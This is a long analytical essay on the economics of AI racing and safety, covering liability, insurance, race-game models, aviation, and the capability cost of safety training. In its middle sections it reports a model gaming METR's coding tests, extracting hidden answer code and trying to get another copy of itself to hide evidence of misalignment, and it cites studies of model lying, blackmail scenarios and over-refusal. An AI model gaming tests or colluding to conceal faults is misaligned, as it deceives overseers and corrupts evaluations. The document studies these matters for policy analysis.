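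The problem is most severe for rare harms. If a precaution prevents an accident with a probability of 0.1%, and skipping it still brings an expected gain of 5, the internalised loss would have to exceed 5,000, or fifty times the prize, to make the precaution worthwhile.

Charging a company before an accident would get around this limit. An insurer that had to cover the harm of 1,000 would charge a company about 100 more in premiums for skipping the precaution, far more than the 5 the company would gain. But the insurer would need enough capital to pay claims and a way to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk, which is hard because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to calculate from.

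Legal scholars disagree about how central liability should be. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, also writing in Lawfare, expect the threat of lawsuits and settlements to encourage safer practices. But they give tort law, which governs compensation for harm, a subsidiary role, and would choose administrative regulation if they could have only one of the two. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI.

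An advantage of Weil's position is that a regulator doesn't need to know the best precautions in advance, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for them itself. This matters if regulators struggle to keep up with the technology, a difficulty that a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls AI regulation's "pacing problem". The argument is strongest for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for, and much weaker for a catastrophe.

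The type of liability also matters. In a law-review article, Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. He describes regulation of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) before release as anaemic, which for now leaves much of the regulating to the courts. Under negligence, a precaution protects a company from lawsuits only if a court would have expected the company to take it. A new and unusual precaution might therefore prevent a good deal of harm without reducing its developer's liability.

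### A race in which others may find out

Of the three models below, one places the internalised loss in lost sales, another in a supplier's fees, and the third in the value that a catastrophe would destroy. None estimates the loss from actual accidents.

In the race game of Han and colleagues, others discover a racer's unsafe work with probability f, and the racer then loses its benefit for that round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game and interprets this loss as customers refusing the product because of safety concerns. A safe rival then takes the whole market for that round.

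With a benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and unsafe development 50% faster, the payoffs in a long race are:

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4f |
| Unsafe | 2.4(1 − f) | 2(1 − f²) |

The unsafe payoffs also shrink with the risk of a setback. Comparing racers that are always safe with racers that are always unsafe gives these thresholds:

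| Found-out probability per round | Safety spreads if the setback risk is above | Racers earn more if all are safe, at a setback risk above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 64% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |

In this model, once the chance of unsafe work being found out reaches about 49%, safety spreads even if unsafe work never causes a setback. Racers may then be more careful than is good for their own profits, so Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in some long races. They count only the racers' payoffs, so their recommendation is a poor guide to how much monitoring the public should want.

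In a short race, the same detection has almost no effect. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps, an unsafe racer that beats a safe one earns 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from the market. Even if others were certain to find out in every round, the setback risk at which safety spreads would fall only from 78% to 76%. Han and colleagues find the same result for short races even if a racer loses its market benefits in every later round too.

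A penalty in a short race therefore has to put the prize at risk. Suppose there is no risk of a setback, but a racer caught working unsafely loses its licence to operate, and its rival takes the prize. The payoffs imply that safety spreads if the chance of being caught over the whole race is above about 59%. A company that expects to win the entire market within a few years may accept a fine or a bad quarter, but not the loss of its licence.

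Who competes with whom can also affect how safely racers behave. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate the game on networks in which each racer competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe development becomes less common in almost all settings when a few racers have many more connections than the rest, though a regular grid changes very little. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole population through a few well-connected racers. It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI, because the simulations have 100 to 1,024 racers and the real race has only a handful.

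### Companies that pay for a supplier's mistakes

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the companies that build products on a provider's language model lose business when it fails, rather than the provider. These companies could be competing travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's.

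The agency's cost per unit is a + b/N^β, as described earlier, where b is the size of the penalty and N the effective amount of safety data. A regulator that raises fines for accidents raises b. If β is 1 and the agencies do some safety training themselves, the best N grows with the square root of b. Quadrupling the penalty then doubles the amount of safety data and halves the accident rate. Higher fines reduce accidents in this model, but each further reduction takes a much larger increase in the penalty.

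The provider receives only part of the benefit of its own safety training, so it may collect far too little safety data. If it bargains for half of the gain through a subscription fee, and the value of its data to the agencies is the square root of the quantity, the formulas imply that it will collect only about a quarter as much as would be best for the industry as a whole.

This shortfall does not necessarily make the final product less safe. As long as the agencies carry out some training themselves, they fill the gap, though at a higher cost. If the provider does all the training, nobody fills the gap and the final product may be less safe. According to the paper, the results are similar if the provider is instead made liable for accidents.

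Rivalry between the agencies raises safety above the level that would maximise the industry's profits, but that is a low standard. The paper also uses a broader measure that includes customers' gains from cheaper products. If the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on the paper's scale), they invest more in safety than would be best by this measure only when there are at least eight agencies. Neither measure directly counts the harm that accidents do to customers, so the right level of safety is probably higher than either implies.

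A required minimum level of safety never lowers investment in the model, but it reduces profits. If the minimum is too strict, the agencies may stop using the language model, or the provider may leave the market.

The paper excludes catastrophic risks, which is important to its argument. A company can see how often its chatbot gives bad advice and how the rate falls as it adds training data, but it can't measure its progress in the same way against an event that has never happened. A penalty is also of little use if the company doesn't survive the catastrophe to pay it.

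### The contest and the unpriced hazard

A company might race because it wants to win, or because other people bear most of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates these motives in its three-lab scenario.

In the paper's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals would win with a probability of 55%, compared with one third if all three were level. The paper calls the danger that each lab poses to the others the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss.

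The paper measures the strength of these motives by how much another month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that maximised the three labs' joint value, they would delay if the reduction were at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires 8.25 points, of which 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

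Removing one motive at a time gives the following results. The paper reports all the figures except the duration of 37 months, which follows from its formula.

| Scenario | Computing used for capability research | Months to complete the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both motives present | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab also counts the other labs' losses | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
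| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Either change greatly slows the race, because each motive strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large.

For this reason, we can't say exactly how much of the danger comes from the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality has been removed closes only 39%, and the average of the two is 65%. If the race began with a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average would be 44%, and making labs count each other's losses would slow them more than removing the contest.

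The paper sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put exactly half of their computing into research, and that choice largely determines how important the contest looks. The more useful result is the qualitative one that making labs bear more of the danger could slow a race a great deal, even if winning stayed just as attractive.

However, the required charge could be very large. By the paper's formulas, each lab would have to weigh a catastrophe at about 11 times its own loss to slow down as much as it would without the contest, and at about 33 times to match the common rule. A lab could not pay such a sum after a catastrophe, which would have destroyed everything it had (the judgment-proof problem). The charge would have to come beforehand, as a fee or an insurance premium that rises with the risk.

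Even the common rule would not be strict enough for the public, because it accounts only for the value the three labs stand to lose and not for anyone else's losses.

The paper also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to put in place internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

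The paper predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as it did before. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. They could also raise the probability that unsafe companies are found out, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results, and customers cannot leave a company over results that nobody outside it has read. These are all predictions, and the paper reports no observations of the accord's effects.

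One lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three. If it cuts its research to the level that rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A penalty that applied to only one developer, for instance because only its country enforced it, would presumably also be much less effective than one that applied to all of them.

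### The example of aviation

Aviation is the most encouraging example of an industry that became safer in response to accidents. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline below 1 in 98 million.

The market did not produce this record on its own. Bauranov (2026) recounts in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that for the first two decades after the Wright brothers' 1903 flight, pilots had no licences, nobody inspected aircraft, and there was no air traffic control or federal regulation. The first passenger died in 1908. The first formal accident investigation, in 1912, established the principle of studying crashes to prevent similar failures, but no institution had the power to act on it.

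Investigators now have much more influence. Bauranov describes a crash after which Brazilian and French safety bodies shared their findings under international agreements. The accident changed training, equipment and procedures at hundreds of airlines around the world, including many that had no part in the crash and paid none of its costs.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* uses aviation software as an example of a product whose safety consumers cannot evaluate. Regulators and investigators evaluate it for them, and can ground an aircraft or withdraw a licence. So customers' ignorance about AI does not by itself rule out a similar system, provided somebody competent checks its safety for them.

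People who check a product's safety need honest information from its maker. *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says that Boeing knowingly withheld information from regulators about a design flaw in an automated flight system. Two of its aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had strong reasons to fear a crash and worked in an industry with strict rules and a long tradition of investigating accidents, but this was not enough to prevent the crashes. An AI company under similar pressure might behave no better, particularly if outsiders know less about its systems than aviation regulators know about aircraft.

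Aviation also depends on open reporting, which liability can discourage. Anyone who works in the US aviation system can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts pool the reports to look for warning signs before an accident. According to the University of North Dakota article, people might hesitate to report without these protections. A company that expects to pay heavily for every fault it admits has a reason to keep few records. A system for AI would therefore need to protect reports of near misses while still making companies pay for actual harm, and these aims can conflict.

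AI currently lacks much of what made aviation's system work. An air crash is usually obvious, happens at a known time and involves a known aircraft, while some of the harms that Kolt describes might go unnoticed for years. Aviation also has shared investigations, whereas Bauranov, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the United States for treating each robotaxi company's safety failures as that company's own problem. If regulators have not pooled the lessons of car accidents, which are easy to see, they are unlikely to have pooled the lessons of failures inside an AI laboratory.

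AI developers also have much less time than aviation had. Aviation became safe over about a century by learning from one accident after another, which was possible because even the worst crash left the industry and its regulators intact. The same method could work for chatbots that give bad advice, but not if the first accident were a catastrophe.

New institutions could supply some of the missing conditions. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines registration for frontier models, and both registration and identification for autonomous agents (AI systems that act with little supervision). If every agent had an identity linked to a responsible company, more harms would be traceable. If no one could sell a model without a valid registration, a regulator could withdraw the registration, which would matter to a company in a race.

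## Everyday reliability and protection against catastrophe

Competition might lead developers to improve one kind of safety while neglecting another. A race model with a single safety variable cannot represent this. The most important distinction is probably between everyday reliability and protection against catastrophe.

Everyday reliability means doing what the user asked, without errors, deception or unwanted actions, in ordinary use. Customers notice it and pay for it, so it often raises performance. Catastrophe protection guards against rare, very large harms, such as a system escaping its developer's control or helping someone kill large numbers of people. Customers rarely notice this protection, and a developer may pay for it for years without visible return.

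Many precautions do some of both. The table runs roughly from those that mostly serve everyday reliability to those that mostly protect against catastrophe.

| Measure | Value in ordinary use | Value against catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | Makes the system useful for almost any task | Helps only if the system still follows instructions when it is more capable and nobody is checking |
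| Honesty | Users can rely on what the system tells them | Developers can believe its reports about its own actions |
| Preventing test-gaming (passing a test by exploiting its flaws) | Work that passes its tests also does the job | Safety tests become more trustworthy |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Little, and the system may refuse harmless requests too | Makes misuse harder |
| Securing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | None that users can see | Stops thieves from running the model without safeguards |
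| Testing for loss of control | Little | Warns the developer before release |
| Delaying release | Negative, since users have to wait | Leaves time for tests and repairs |

The ranking is only approximate. For instance, users gain nothing directly from secure weights, but even a selfish racer has a reason to keep the weights from rivals because they are a valuable trade secret.

Refusing dangerous requests can be almost entirely separate from the quality of the model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that adds new risks as governments write them into law, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, entirely because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Among models tested on their own behaviour, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer has to build and maintain such a filter separately, and it does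 not improve the model's answers to other requests.

### How much has to spill over

Work on everyday reliability may still protect against catastrophe as a side effect. Let r be a developer's effort on reliability and z its dedicated effort on catastrophe protection. If a share φ of the reliability effort also protects against catastrophe, then

protection = z + φr.

At φ = 0, reliability work gives no protection at all. At φ = 1, it protects as well as dedicated work does.

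Suppose competition leads the developer to raise r from 0.3 to 0.6 and cut z from 0.3 to 0.1. Protection then goes from 0.3 + 0.3φ to 0.1 + 0.6φ, so it improves only if φ is above two thirds.

| Spillover φ | Protection before | Protection after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The developer's total safety effort rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in every row, so its safety budget would be a misleading measure of its protection against catastrophe unless the spillover were large.

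The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why effort might shift this way. They considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, a stronger reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, or to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

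For an AI developer, customers play the role of the employer. They can judge and reward everyday reliability, but they cannot judge protection against catastrophe.

A small extension of the illustration shows how strong the effect has to be. Suppose the next unit of dedicated effort costs z + γr, where γ measures how much reliability work competes with it for the same staff and computers. Suppose also that each unit is worth a fixed amount v to the developer, because of regulation or its own convictions. The developer adds dedicated effort until the cost reaches v, so

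z = v − γr, and protection = v + (φ − γ)r.

More reliability work improves protection only if φ is greater than γ. In the example, v = 0.5 and γ = ⅔. If the developer gave catastrophe protection its own team and budget, γ would be close to zero, and reliability work would improve protection even if the spillover were small. This matches Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate the tasks.

### The case for large spillovers

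Some people who work on alignment expect the spillover to be large, at least for the methods that developers most want to use. They call it a "negative alignment tax" when aligning a system also makes it more capable. A related term, "alignment windfall", means an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months.

Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Before this step, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives and may fail to follow a request. Afterwards it is far more useful and less likely to produce toxic or dangerous text. Companies adopted the method because it improved their products, so nobody had to persuade them to accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety.

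Other proposed windfalls include research assistants that divide a question into small steps a person can check. Researchers stake their reputations on the answers, so a company that sells such an assistant earns money by making it accurate and transparent. Tools for examining how a model works internally could help a company fix ordinary faults as well as find hidden aims. A more speculative idea is to build systems that treat people's interests as part of their own goals, which might make them better at cooperating and less likely to cause harm.

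The strategic case is that companies search hard for anything that makes money, so a profitable safety method will spread even to careless racers, who would never adopt it for the sake of safety.

Preventing test-gaming is probably the best current example of a precaution that customers would pay for. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long people need to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

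GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
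| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours also does not show how much capability honest behaviour would add, because some of the tasks may have been too hard for the model, while it might have solved others without cheating.

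Even so, a customer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The 11.3-hour figure is closer to what the model could do for that customer. Transformer puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to reduce cheating, apart from any concern about catastrophe.

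### Reasons to expect less

Making a model behave better in tests does not necessarily make it safer. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

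If training mainly taught a model to hide its faults, φ would be negative. The product would appear more reliable while its developer lost the warning signs it needed. METR credits OpenAI with reducing this danger by not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

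Learning from human feedback has a related weakness. It relies on people to recognise bad answers, so it rewards whatever looks good to them. This works reasonably well for a customer-service chatbot but may work much less well for systems whose plans nobody can fully check, and protection against catastrophe matters most for those systems. A method can therefore improve every current product and still fail to align more capable ones.

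The method also combines several aims. Training a model to give helpful answers makes it more useful, but training it to refuse dangerous requests probably does not. A company could keep the helpfulness training and drop the refusal training, and might gain customers as a result. So the method as a whole can earn back its cost even though the part that protects against catastrophe is a net cost.

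Reliability also encourages people to use AI in more places. Language models sometimes invent facts, as when a chatbot makes up a company's policies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that the resulting accidents have stayed small because unreliable models are slow to spread into high-stakes work, such as core activities in finance. Solving the problem would remove this obstacle to using them there.

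A modest increase in use could cancel the benefit of better protection. In the illustration with φ = 0.8, protection rises from 0.54 to 0.58, so the unprotected part falls from 0.46 to 0.42. If risk is proportional to the unprotected part times the amount of use, an increase in use of about 10% returns risk to its old level. Even with complete spillover, an increase of a third would be enough.

Supporters of windfalls reply that companies will build more capable systems anyway, so it is better if the methods they use also make those systems somewhat safer. That is a good reason to develop such methods, but they could replace dedicated safety work only if the spillover were large, which this argument does not show.

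### Whether capable models are safer

If φ were large, one might expect the models that do best on ordinary tasks to be safer in other ways too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks simply measure general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, and used it as a single capability score because it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They measured the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with all safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. The correlation is 1 when both rank the models in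 the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Whether people prefer the answers (two benchmarks) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising stronger AI (two benchmarks) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
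| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards (three methods) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three subjects) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was about 0.68. More capable models thus tended to give answers that people like and to have more correct beliefs about the world, but they did not tend to be more resistant to misuse. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the result for weapons is nearly true by definition, because a model with more general knowledge will usually have more knowledge of weapons too.

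The choice of measure can greatly change the result. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. A company using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration when its model had mainly become more knowledgeable.

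These correlations show only whether more capable models score better on safety, not whether safety work makes a model more capable. They are also old, since the sample included models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than those of 2026.

Later studies mostly agree that good conduct does not simply follow from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated honesty from accuracy, which earlier tests had often confused. They asked a model a factual question in neutral terms to find out what it believed. Then they gave it a reason to say something else, and counted a lie if its statement contradicted its belief.

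Across 27 models, the computing used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The researchers attribute higher honesty scores to choices in design and later training. Some situations involved a request to help deceive other people. A customer who wanted a misleading press statement might prefer the less honest model, so the market does not reward every kind of honesty.

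*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several researchers who build benchmarks for AI agents have preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Agents also often recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway.

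A more recent study gives reason for caution about any general rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the knowledge of models released in 2024 and 2025 with their conduct. Knowledge correlated with success at customer-service tasks at 0.60. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40. The samples are too small to tell whether the relationship really weakened.

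Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Models from different developers often had different safety scores even when their level of knowledge was similar. Wang and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and do not claim to know the cause. Together, these results and the honesty results suggest that a developer's choices matter a good deal, as one would expect if conduct under pressure depended on dedicated effort and general improvement helped only modestly.

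### Why rare harms get less attention

Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies more strongly when there are fewer good measures of catastrophe protection. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to the share of tests a model passes and ignore how severe a failure would be. On these benchmarks, a system that gives a slightly rude answer once in a hundred tests gets the same score as one that helps with a biological weapon once in a hundred. A developer can therefore usually raise its score by fixing common, minor faults.

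Trout makes the commercial version of this argument. He distinguishes accidents that harm a company's own customers from those that harm outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. Competition already encourages companies to prevent small, frequent accidents that harm customers, because they reduce sales. For example, a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

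Companies have much less to gain from preventing a rare catastrophe than from improving everyday reliability. Nobody can be sure the work has succeeded, and any benefit may come long after the race for customers is over. Rivals can also copy the results of basic safety research without paying for it. Start-ups that lose money have another reason to delay this work, because they are more likely to fail by falling behind than through a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

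Trout used to think the judgment-proof problem was the main reason AI companies take too little care. He now thinks the race for market share may distort their decisions at least as much. The largest technology companies could pay a claim of $20 billion, and he doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if they had to keep that much cash on hand at all times.

His evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks consists partly of news reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems. These reports show that neglect occurs, but not how common it is.

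Trout also cites a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% of whom thought safety research should have more or much more priority. Some respondents saw a description of safety research that included everyday harms such as biased decisions, and others saw one that left them out. The combined total for "more" and "much more" was about the same in both groups, but fewer respondents chose "much more" when the description included everyday harms. Trout infers that the experts considered catastrophic risks especially neglected.

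The survey is rather weak evidence for this. It asked for opinions about priorities and did not measure what companies spend. The inference also depends on how people responded to a small change in wording. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund his research. His economic argument is more convincing, because it explains why a company might sincerely care about safety and still put most of its effort into fixing faults customers can see.

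Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally from a single insurer owned by the developers it covers. In the illustration, premiums that fell when a developer took more care would raise v, the value to the developer of dedicated effort. An insurer could also pay for safety research, which would lower γ because the work would no longer compete with product development for the developer's staff. Both effects depend on whether the insurer can judge protection against catastrophe better than customers can.

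## What safety training does to the capabilities of language models

Researchers measure how safety training affects a language model's abilities by testing the same model before and after the training, since comparing different models cannot show this effect. A drop in scores suggests a tradeoff and a rise suggests complementarity, at least for that model and that kind of training.

### Measuring the loss

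The simplest measure is a subtraction. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for reasoning models (language models that write out their reasoning before they answer), defines the change as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J(θ₀) is the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax.

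This definition attributes the whole change to safety, although further training of any kind can raise or lower a model's scores. A better test adds a control, a copy of the same starting model that gets the same amount of computing but only ordinary training. Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 57 afterwards. If the control also drops, to 58, safety accounts for one of the three points lost. If the control rises to 64, the tax is seven points, because the developer lost three points and missed a gain of four. There can be a tax even when a model improves during safety training, if ordinary training would have improved it more. In a race, the comparison with the control matters most, because rivals are also putting their computing to use.

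The tests also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful ones. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, therefore measure both the false acceptance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it declines.

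The evidence here covers only the first of Leike's three alignment taxes, the loss of performance. The training can take little time and computing power. In the experiment below with the largest performance loss, it took 10 minutes on eight chips.

### Why scores fall or rise

A language model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training adjusts those weights to fit new examples. If the examples are all refusals of harmful questions, the model can lose some of its ability to solve equations, because nothing in the examples preserves it. Researchers call this forgetting, and any narrow set of training data can cause it. The obvious remedy is to mix in ordinary data.

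A model may also keep an ability but decline to use it. It might refuse a question about mixing cleaning products because the question resembles one about making poison gas. This is called over-refusal, and including harmless examples in the training data should reduce it.

A third cause, which is harder to remove, is that safety and an ability may depend on the same internal features, so changing one changes the other. For example, persuading readers and manipulating them both require a good idea of what they believe.

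Training can raise a model's test scores without adding new knowledge, by teaching it to use what it already knows. A model that follows instructions better is more likely to answer the question asked, in the form the test requires.

Early studies found both losses and gains in capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the safety tax, the loss of capability caused by safety training. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that training from human feedback lowered scores on some language tasks, and they reduced the losses by mixing in pretraining data, the general text the model first learned from. Bai and colleagues (2022) found a loss in small models and a gain in large ones.

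Lin and colleagues (2023) measured forgetting more systematically. Their models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Of the remedies they tried, averaging the model's weights from before and after training worked best. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that safety training always causes a loss, which the gain in large models already contradicts.

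### A loss of 31 points

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a very large loss of capability. They started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had trained from an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, using worked examples of reasoning. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

They tried two versions of this training. One used DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, in which the same short piece of reasoning precedes every refusal. The milder version used examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model reasons at length about the request before responding.

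To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers. To measure reasoning, they used two sets of mathematics problems (AIME24 and MATH500) and a set of PhD-level science questions (GPQA).

| Stage | Harmful answers | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
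| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points and left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

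Dividing the loss by the improvement gives a rough equivalent of τ, the performance lost per unit of safety. Training on the DirectRefusal data lowered accuracy by about 0.52 points for each point by which harmful answers fell, more than double the roughly 0.24 points lost with the SafeChain data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because SafeChain left many more harmful answers, and removing the last ones may reduce accuracy the most.

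The short reasoning in DirectRefusal is probably part of the explanation. The model was trained on thousands of examples of brief reasoning, which is poorly suited to competition mathematics. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy, so length cannot be the full explanation.

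Results for two other reasoning models suggest that some of the loss has little to do with safety. When Huang and colleagues trained a model called LIMO32B on SafeChain, its GPQA accuracy fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. After the same training, a model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning examples lost only one point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

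The SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues conjecture that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own reasoning. If so, examples unrelated to safety, such as ones about gardening, might have done similar harm if they were equally unlike that reasoning. A control with the same amount of ordinary training would help to settle this, but their main comparison lacks one.

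What counts as harmful is also open to debate, since the paper's example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word. Before SafeChain training, the reasoning model worked out the word. Afterwards, it still tried to answer but could no longer find the word, so in this example the training made the model less able without making it more careful.

### Gentler training

Later methods are designed to change the model less. During safety training, some freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, while others use examples written by the model itself or a similar one.

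*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that is unusually good at mathematics. In each round, the method creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the model's weights towards the copies that did best. A penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The training uses only 30 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and rewards helpful answers to the harmless ones.

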